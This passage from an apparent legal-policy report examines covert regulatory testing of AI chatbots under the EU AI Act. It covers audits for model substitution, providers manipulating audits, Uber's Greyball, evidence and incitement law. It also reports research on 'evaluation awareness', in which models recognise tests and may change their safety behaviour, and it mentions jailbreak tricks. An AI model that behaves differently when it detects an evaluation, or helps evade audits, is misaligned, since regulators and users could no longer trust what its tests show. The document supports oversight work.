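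Smaller differences take many more questions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4%, the inspector would need about 1,140 independent questions for each kind of account. She would need even more to allow for the similarity between answers from the same account.

If 300 independent questions produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 questions without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The rule of three puts the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence at about 3 divided by the number of questions. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the official would therefore need about 3,000 questions without a failure. If her 300 questions came from six accounts with the correlation assumed above, she could rule out only rates above roughly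 3.4%.

Even a very high z value shows only that the two groups of accounts were treated differently, not why. Before accusing anyone, the official should check whether a staged release or a difference in subscriptions could explain the difference, and ask the provider which settings applied to each account on the days of the test.

### Is it the model that the provider claims?

The official may also want to know whether an API runs the model named on the price list. Under the AI Act, the answer can determine which authority is in charge. Most research on this question was prompted by customers' worries that a provider might secretly use a cheaper model, but a regulator could use many of the same methods.

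Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out an early general version in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a reference copy of the model, such as the published weights run on her own computer. She then compares the answers character by character. If answers from the same source match each other noticeably better than they match answers from the other source, the API is probably serving something other than the reference model.

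In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as compressing the model to save computing power or adding a hidden watermark. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but was less reliable with closely related Llama models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered in summer 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed. The paper discloses this, and according to the paper the company learned of the results only on publication.

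A different answer pattern does not necessarily mean a different model. The provider may have compressed the right model or set it to pick likely words more often. Later research has tried to make the tests cheaper, more sensitive, or less likely to flag honest providers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks where each API answer ranks among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the API answers should fall evenly across the ranks. The paper applies the test to compressed, retrained and completely replaced models, and to three public APIs.

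*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 at a lower price or in places where the maker doesn't sell it. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three resellers by fingerprinting, which means sending specially written questions and finding the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised.

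Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on endpoints they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. Errors at these rates can hardly explain 11 mismatches, although a match with another model doesn't prove the seller's intent.

The study also shows why an official should buy directly from the provider. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through the resellers. Under one method of tricking models into harmful answers, it scored about 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. An authority that tested the resellers' version would have underestimated both the accuracy and the harmfulness of the official product.

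*AgentProv* (autumn 2026) points out that a text comparison might accuse an honest provider, because the provider's standing instructions can change a model's wording so much that the tests reject the right model. It therefore looks at which tools an AI agent chooses in set situations. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its experiments, but it only works for services that let the model use tools.

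*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A provider's legitimate settings tend to shift all the scores a little, while a substitute model leaves a few answers very surprising even after the auditor corrects for that shift. The method counts those answers.

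*API-TAIL* raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits on 26 endpoints that appeared honest. When a substitute model answered a tenth of the requests, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Model equality testing and the rank-based test detected none of these mixtures in the main comparisons, once the researchers had set them to tolerate the same honest variation. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one of the 16 set-ups, where the substitute was the previous release from the developer's own platform. It also needs the weights of the claimed model, which the makers of many leading chatbots don't publish.

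According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and have to verify the model afterwards, without internal logs. The paper proposes using the reasoning summaries that some services display to do this.

An official has an easier task if she wants to know whether the provider treats her authority differently, because she doesn't need to identify the model. Model equality testing can compare any two sets of answers, so she can use those from the open accounts as the reference and those from the undercover accounts as the sample. This may reveal a difference that her own questions about disclosure would miss. The test would be simplest with an API, because a chatbot's memory and hidden instructions could produce a difference on their own.

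### Audits that a provider can manipulate

Another line of research assumes that the provider knows about the audit and wants to pass it without improving its product. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes this as a game in which the provider knows what the auditor is measuring and can adapt its answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) adds that this is easier if the provider receives all the questions at once, because it can work out its true answers, see that they look unfair, and change them until they pass. The auditor's main defence is to know in advance roughly what honest answers would look like, so that altered ones stand out.

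*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few answers a provider may have to change to pass a test. For example, a hiring tool should recommend men and women at similar rates. If an authority submits 200 applications from each group and the gap between their recommendation rates is one percentage point more than the authority allows, the provider can pass by changing two answers. In general, the smallest number of changes is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, here 0.01 × 200.

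The authority could include some applications for which it already knows the tool's real answer. If the answer in the audit differs, it has caught the manipulation. But if only two answers in 400 were changed, this would rarely happen. The formula from Godinot and colleagues gives about a 2% chance of catching the manipulation with five such checks and about 18% with 50, assuming that each check has an 80% chance of going unnoticed by the provider.

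Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which answers the authority reads. The provider answers far more applications than the authority will read, for example 2,000, and commits to its answers. The authority then reads 400 of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the provider from learning which ones it read. Since the authority might read any answer, a provider trying to manipulate the test would have to change answers throughout the pool. In experiments with data on credit, criminal justice and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped much less when one group made up only 8% of the pool, because changing a few answers in a small group has a large effect on its average.

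This method falls between disclosed access and an undercover purchase. The provider knows that an audit is taking place and has to cooperate, but doesn't know which answers matter. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could obtain the known answers through the provider's public API, and an official could do this undercover with an ordinary customer account. The check suits a hiring tool that gives the same application the same score each time. With a chatbot, a changed answer might only be random variation.

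### Could the company recognise the customer?

A provider may check customers' identities to prevent fraud, look at payment details to collect its fees, and monitor usage to stop abuse. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their services to certain countries, and that OpenAI warns of suspension for access from elsewhere. Information from any of these practices could reveal an undercover regulator, though the practices are not evidence that a company is looking for one.

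Identity checks are the hardest obstacle, because the official cannot use a forged document. Payments can reveal which authority she works for, as the Dutch finance ministry found. Her usage may also attract attention, since most subscribers don't start by asking hundreds of pointed questions. The provider's abuse team might block her account for breaking the terms of service without suspecting that she is an official. The results should include blocked accounts, since leaving them out could make the service look worse than it is.

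The best-known precedent is the ride-hailing company Uber's use of a software tool called Greyball. In March 2017, *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program* (Vanian, 2017) relayed a New York Times report that Uber had used the tool for three years. Greyball was part of a programme against people Uber suspected of violating its terms of service, but it also helped drivers avoid officials in cities where the company was in dispute with regulators.

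Officials in those cities were trying to order rides as ordinary customers, much as a market surveillance official would subscribe to a chatbot. According to Fortune (2017), Uber identified them partly by their behaviour in the app and their payment cards. It then showed them a fake version of the app with cars that did not exist. An official who didn't know about Greyball might have concluded that hardly any Uber drivers were available. On 8 March, five days after the first reports, Uber's chief security officer said the company would no longer use the tool against officials.

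Greyball shows that a company can build such a system and keep it secret for years, but the comparison with AI has limits. Uber wanted to prevent officials from getting a ride at all, so they could at least tell that something had gone wrong. An official would get no such clue from a chatbot that was only slightly more careful with them than with other customers.

Godinot and colleagues recount a more recent case, reported by Reuters in 2025, that involved no secret accounts. Regulators and researchers can search the advertisements on Meta's platforms in a tool called the Ad Library. According to the report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used there to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This removed some scams, but because Meta concentrated on what the regulators were searching for, the market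 looked cleaner to them than a systematic check of advertisers would have justified.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI provider recognising an auditor's account and answering it differently from other customers. The studies above found altered models, unannounced changes and resellers that probably sold the wrong product, but none of them traced a difference to the identity of the person asking. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their tests, because doing so might have changed how the services behaved. Their study therefore does not show whether the resellers would have reacted to being contacted.

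The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because finding such treatment would require running matched accounts under both identities, and the published audits mostly compare an API with a reference model or with its own earlier behaviour. But a provider that gave such treatment would run a serious risk, as Chauvin and colleagues note of companies that might try to fool their monitoring. The special treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and its discovery would do more damage than an undisclosed update would.

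### Could the model recognise the question?

The model itself may also behave differently in a test, even without information from the company's customer records. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". The clues might include an artificial problem, an unusually tidy request or a question from a well-known set of tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real chats and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind each record was. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

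The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest, so models released since may score higher still.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. They regard the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Their real sessions came from public sources and may differ from a provider's actual traffic. The model that had written the real sessions also affected the result, accounting for about 11% of the variation in one experiment.

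Recognition matters to a regulator only if it changes behaviour, which their study did not measure. Li and colleagues cite other evidence that it can, from experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or weakened its internal signals of being in a test. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Neither result shows how often an ordinary chatbot answers a regulator's question differently from a customer's.

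Comparing undercover and open accounts cannot show whether the model detects test questions, because both accounts ask the same kind of question. The official needs a second comparison, within the undercover accounts, between formal test questions and questions from real life. Users who complained could let her reuse their conversations, with private details removed. If the companion chatbot admits to being an AI in 99% of the formal tests but in only 90% of the conversations based on complaints, the customer's identity is unlikely to explain the difference. The model may have detected the tests, or the real conversations may be longer and more emotional. She can narrow down the explanation by making the two sets similar in length and subject.

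Questions from published tests are a poor choice for an undercover purchase because models can recognise them. In a study by Li and colleagues, three leading models gave a group of well-known tests an average score above 0.83, where 1 means the model called them tests in response to every prompt. Those questions are still useful for comparing products, but a good result on them is weak evidence of what customers receive, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

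Recognising a test can also make a product look worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it treats the situation as unreal. The provider of the companion chatbot could say that its model took the official's question as role-play and stayed in character. That defence would be hard to maintain if the model gave the same answers to people who asked sincerely.

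## Would the evidence stand up?

The record of an undercover test should stand up if the authority can prove what the system answered, had a legal basis for the purchase, and lets the provider see and contest the evidence. The authority's case is weakest when the breach appeared only after the official worked hard to provoke it. No court seems to have ruled on a covert test of an AI system, so the closest guidance comes from drug cases, a tax case and the AI Act's procedural rules.

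Suppose a model maker offers the companion chatbot described earlier. An AI Office official using a cover account asks it whether she is talking to a real person, and it says yes. The AI Office wants to fine the company, but the company denies that its chatbot would give such an answer.

### Proving that the chatbot gave the answer

Article 14(5) of the Market Surveillance Regulation allows evidence in any format. Article 75a(1) does not include this provision among the AI Office's powers, but that should make little difference, because the Court of Justice confirmed in *Dalmine* (2007), a cartel case, that EU courts evaluate evidence freely and judge it on its reliability.

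A screenshot alone is not very reliable, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before capturing it. The official should film the whole session from login onwards, save the data that her browser received, and note the conversation's ID number. She can then compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and have a certified service attach a qualified time stamp. Under Regulation (EU) No 910/2014, which covers electronic signatures and related services, courts presume that such a stamp shows the right time and that nobody has changed the data since.

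The stamp proves that the file existed that evening, but not that the chatbot wrote the text, since a forger could have stamped a fake file too. The best confirmation comes from the provider's own systems. Many chatbots let customers download their history, and the official can do this without attracting attention. The provider would then have to dispute its own export. But an export usually lacks the model version and the filter settings, so the AI Office needs the provider's internal records for those.

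The AI Office can still act if the company has replaced the model by the time the case opens. Under Article 75c(8), it has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach. The official may not have to prove which model answered, because the duty to disclose that users are dealing with an AI applies to the chatbot as a system. The product and the date may be enough. The model version matters more if the company says that a faulty update caused the answer and was live for only a few hours.

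### Ordering the provider to keep its logs

An order to retain data under Article 75a(6)(b) goes to the company, so the company always learns that the AI Office is interested. If the order lists the cover accounts, it exposes them too. The AI Office could avoid this by ordering the company to keep every conversation from March, for example, but the company would then have to store the private chats of perhaps millions of people, which would be hard to defend as proportionate.

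A compromise would be to order the company to keep its model versions, filter settings and records of changes for the whole month, along with the conversations of all accounts opened in one country in a particular week. Those conversations would include the official's.

She should finish her undercover sessions before the order goes out, but she can't delay the order for long, because the company may routinely delete old logs. Its privacy notice may state how long it keeps them.

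The date of the retention order also matters legally. Article 75a(2) lets the AI Office use the powers "referred to in paragraph 1" before it opens an investigation, but the retention power is in paragraph 6. A company could therefore argue that it need not obey a retention order sent before the investigation opens. The AI Office could reply that paragraph 6 does not require an open investigation. It can avoid the dispute by opening the investigation and sending the order on the same day. This gives up no secrecy, because the order would alert the company anyway.

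A company that ignores the retention order risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It is less clear whether the AI Office can also impose daily penalty payments, because Article 75c(5) does not list retention orders among the grounds for them. It does list compelling a company "to submit to an investigation", which may be broad enough. National authorities cannot order a company to retain logs, so they would have to demand copies straight away under Article 14(4)(a), which alerts the company just as much.

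If the logs match the recording, the dispute about authenticity is over. If they don't, a court has to decide which to believe. The company controls its logs and could have altered them, but it would also have to make them fit its billing and filter records, and it can be fined for supplying false information. If the company deleted the logs after receiving the order, its denial is hardly credible, but earlier deletion under its normal policy proves nothing.

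### When does a test become incitement?

The company may instead accept that the recording is genuine but say that the official provoked the answer. The leading judgment on this is the European Court of Human Rights' *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998). Two plain-clothes police officers were looking for a drug supplier, and two contacts led them to Francisco Teixeira de Castro, who had no criminal record. The officers said they wanted to buy 20 grams of heroin, and he got it from someone else. A Portuguese court sentenced him to six years in prison, relying mainly on the officers' statements.

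The Court held, by eight votes to one, that he had not had a fair trial. The officers had instigated the offence rather than investigating "in an essentially passive manner", and nothing suggested that he would have committed it without them. No judge had supervised the operation, and the police had no good reason to suspect him. The Court also held that the public interest cannot justify using evidence that results from police incitement, and that the requirements of fairness apply to simple offences as well as complex ones.

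An authority doesn't always need a prior suspicion. In *Mills v. Ireland* (2017), a European Court of Human Rights case, undercover officers in Dublin had asked two strangers in the street whether there was "any weed around". One of them made a phone call, and Robert Mills arrived by car and sold an officer cannabis. He did so twice more within a week. The Court declared his complaint inadmissible. The operation had targeted an area rather than a person, so it did not matter that the police had not suspected him beforehand. The Court looked at how the officers had behaved. An authority that tests every popular companion chatbot is in a similar position.

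The decision in *Mills* quotes examples of improper pressure from an earlier case, including renewing an offer after a refusal, "insistent prompting" and appealing to the seller's compassion. The decision also repeats that officers must document a simulated purchase well enough for someone independent to examine their conduct later.

Both cases involved drug dealers facing prison and were decided under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 gives this protection to people who face a criminal charge, but an administrative fine can count as a criminal charge. In *Engel* (1976) the same court set three criteria for what counts: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and how severe the penalty could be. In *Menarini* (2011) it treated a €6 million fine from Italy's competition authority as criminal, because the fine was severe and its purpose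 was to punish and deter.

Fines under the AI Act have the same purpose and can be much larger, so they would probably count as criminal too. The EU has not joined the Convention, but Article 52(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives Charter rights the same meaning as any corresponding Convention rights. An order to add a notice to the chatbot's first screen probably isn't criminal, because it doesn't punish anyone.

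### Provoking a machine

The case law on incitement protects people from a state that tempts them into an offence and then punishes them for it. Here, the company is accused of putting a badly designed system on the market before the official opened her account. The chatbot has no will for her to influence, and nobody is prosecuting it. Her question reveals a fault that already existed, so in the terms of *Teixeira de Castro*, the company would have committed the breach without her.

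This reply fails if the official's own instructions produced the answer, as when she tells the chatbot to play a human character, asks whether it is human, and it says yes. The reply also doesn't cover pressure on people. If she badgers a salesperson until he promises that a hiring tool will rate applicants' moods, the situation is much closer to the drug cases.

For most tests, the useful question is whether ordinary users could be expected to do what the official did:

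| What the official does | What a bad answer shows | Risk from the incitement objection |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a plain question in several new sessions | What ordinary customers receive | Very low |
| Rewords a refused request or persists for a few messages | How the system treats a stubborn customer | Low, especially if complaints show that real users do the same |
| Copies a trick that circulates online | Whether the provider keeps up with known ways around its safeguards | Moderate, depending on how well known the trick is |
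| Runs software that tries thousands of variations | That a failure exists somewhere | High |

Recital 12 of the 2026 amendment supports some persistence by testers in trying to get past the safeguards of tools that generate intimate images, because those safeguards must take account of foreseeable circumvention. Article 50(1) on disclosure has no similar wording, so the case against the companion chatbot should rest on its answers to plain questions.

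Even if an official has to try hard to get past an image tool's safeguards, the test can still be useful if she then reports the method to the company. If the method still works weeks later, the company can no longer blame the failure on her persistence.

She should hand over the whole sequence of attempts, whatever the method. If the tool produced a prohibited picture on the fortieth attempt, the file must show the 39 refusals, or the company will reveal them itself and accuse her of hiding them.

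### Does secrecy make the evidence unlawful?

Evidence is not inadmissible merely because it was gathered secretly. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2015 judgment in Case C-419/14, *WebMindLicenses*, named after the Hungarian company involved. The company had licensed the know-how for running a website to a firm in another member state with a lower rate of value added tax. Hungarian tax officials suspected that the arrangement was abusive. They relied on intercepted communications and seized e-mails that the authorities had obtained without the company's knowledge in a criminal investigation that was still under way.

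The Court accepted that tax officials could use such evidence, but it required the national court to check that:

- the law provided for the interception and seizure, and they were necessary in the criminal investigation
- the law also authorised the tax officials to use the results, and they needed to do so
- the company had been able to see the evidence and comment on it

The national court must disregard the evidence if the authorities obtained or used it in breach of the right to privacy, if the company could not respond to it, or if the court cannot check that it was obtained lawfully. If nothing else supports the decision, the court must then annul it.

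An undercover chat is far less intrusive than a wiretap because the official reads only what the chatbot sends her, but the AI Office should still prepare for the same checks. The legal basis is Article 14(4)(j), so the evidence is at risk if a court decides that a session with a hosted chatbot is not a sample. A national authority must also have followed its own country's approval rules.

On necessity, the Court of Justice of the European Union asked whether a simple inspection or a request for information would have been enough. This somewhat supports the last-resort reading of recital 40, but neither method would show what an unsuspecting subscriber receives.

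The AI Office should not rely on the purchase alone, because a decision can survive on other evidence. Complaints that arrived before the purchase are the safest support. Logs obtained afterwards are less safe, because the company could argue that the AI Office would never have asked for them without an unlawful test. *WebMindLicenses* does not settle that argument.

### Contracts, trade secrets, hacking and personal data

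The company may object that the test broke its terms of service, which may forbid false names, automated use and reverse engineering. Article 14(4)(j) largely answers this objection, because it expressly allows a cover identity and reverse engineering. The provision does not mention contracts, but the power would have little effect if any seller could exclude it in its terms. The company may still close the account for breaking its terms, and the power doesn't excuse breaches unrelated to the test, such as reselling access to the service. The Commission has no such power for a bare model, so it can't answer the objection this way.

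Trade secrets could become an issue if the companion chatbot, after a few questions, printed hidden instructions telling it to deny being a machine. Under Article 3 of the Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943, people may lawfully learn a secret by observing or testing a product available to the public. The company could argue that its terms prevent customers from relying on this rule. But the same article also allows any acquisition that EU or national law permits, and point (j) is such a law. The AI Office could therefore use the instructions as evidence. It would still have to comply with the duty of commercial secrecy in Article 17 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which applies through Article 75a(1).

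The company might also accuse the official of unauthorised access to its computers. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under its recital 17, breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. Opening an account in an invented name is therefore not hacking under the directive, though national law may be stricter.

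Point (j) does not authorise anyone to break into a computer. If the official guesses another customer's password, or gets an AI agent to open the provider's internal files, the sampling power gives her no defence. A prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse is harder to classify. A content filter controls what the system will write, not who may enter the computer, so getting past it with words is probably not unauthorised access. Courts have not settled the point, which is another reason to prefer plain questions.

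Data protection law applies whatever statutory power an authority uses. Article 14(2) of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires national authorities to follow the EU's data protection rules, and a parallel regulation for EU institutions binds the AI Office. The company under investigation has little scope to rely on these rules itself. In *WebMindLicenses*, the Court held that the company in that case could not invoke the Charter's right to data protection, because it was not a natural person and its name did not identify one.

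Other people can invoke that right, such as a support agent who joins the chat, a volunteer whose photograph the official uploads, or a stranger whose home address the chatbot reveals. The official should limit who can see the file and save personal details only if the case needs them.

### The provider's right to answer

Before the AI Office can decide that a company has committed a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. Article 75c(2) sets no deadline for the company's reply, but Article 75d(1) applies Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation to these cases, which gives the company an "appropriate period" of at least 10 working days. Providers of general-purpose AI models get at least 21 days under the European Commission's implementing regulation. Ten working days will hardly be appropriate if the company has to trace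 500 sessions in its logs.

The AI Office must hear the company before acting unless the matter is too urgent to wait, for instance because of a danger to health. If it acts first, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. A chatbot's false claim to be human would rarely be that urgent, but an image tool producing child sexual abuse material could be.

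Article 18 also requires the authority to state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. The AI Office would have to give the dates, the questions and answers, and the provision it says the company has broken, not just write that the chatbot misleads users.

Article 75d(2) gives the company access to the AI Office's file, on terms that the two sides negotiate or, if they cannot agree, that the AI Office sets. The company does not get the AI Office's internal documents, its correspondence with national authorities or other confidential information. This article does not apply to national authorities, which follow their own country's rules on access. But they too must let a company comment on the evidence against it, under the general principle that the Court of Justice applied in *WebMindLicenses*.

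### Must the authority reveal its accounts and prompts?

In practice, the authority must reveal the accounts and prompts its case relies on. The company needs the account name and timestamp to find the session in its logs, and the full conversation to argue that the chatbot was playing a role. The authority must also disclose the sessions in which the chatbot answered correctly, because they are needed to calculate the failure rate and may help to clear the company.

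The official's real name is less important, since the cover name is enough to find the logs. But if the company disputes how she conducted the test, it may want to question her. In *Teixeira de Castro* the European Court of Human Rights accepted that investigators may rely on anonymous informants, but it called using their statements to convict someone "a different matter". In *Mills* everyone involved in the operation gave evidence and faced cross-examination.

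Disclosure makes the prompts much less useful for later tests. The company can train its chatbot to answer those 500 questions correctly without fixing the underlying fault. It can also search its records for other accounts that used the same payment card or phone number.

The authority can prepare for this by writing more questions than it needs. For example, it could write 600, pick 500 at random for the case, and keep the other 100 for checking the correction later. Random selection makes the two sets about equally difficult. The company has little claim to see questions that nobody has used against it, and the reserve list can reasonably count as an internal document. For the later check, the official should use new accounts with different payment details. The AI Office has to publish its decision, but only the "main content", so it does not have to print the questions for other providers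 to study.

A confidentiality arrangement would help less. Under the implementing regulation on models, a company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the full file but may not share it with the company. The AI Office could negotiate similar terms in a chatbot case to protect its scoring notes or its plans for other tests. Applying them to the test questions on which the fine is based would be unfair, because outside lawyers can hardly explain a chatbot's answer without asking the engineers who built it. Even the rules on models entitle the company itself to every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts redacted.

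If the company challenges the fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it under Article 75c(6). Such full review matters for a fine that counts as criminal. In *Menarini*, the Italian fine survived because the national courts could examine the whole case.

Many cases may end before any court looks at the recording. Under Article 75b, the company can offer commitments, for example to make the chatbot state that it is an AI whenever a user asks. If the AI Office makes them binding, it can close the case without a fine. It may reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, and the 100 unused questions would be a good way to check whether it has.
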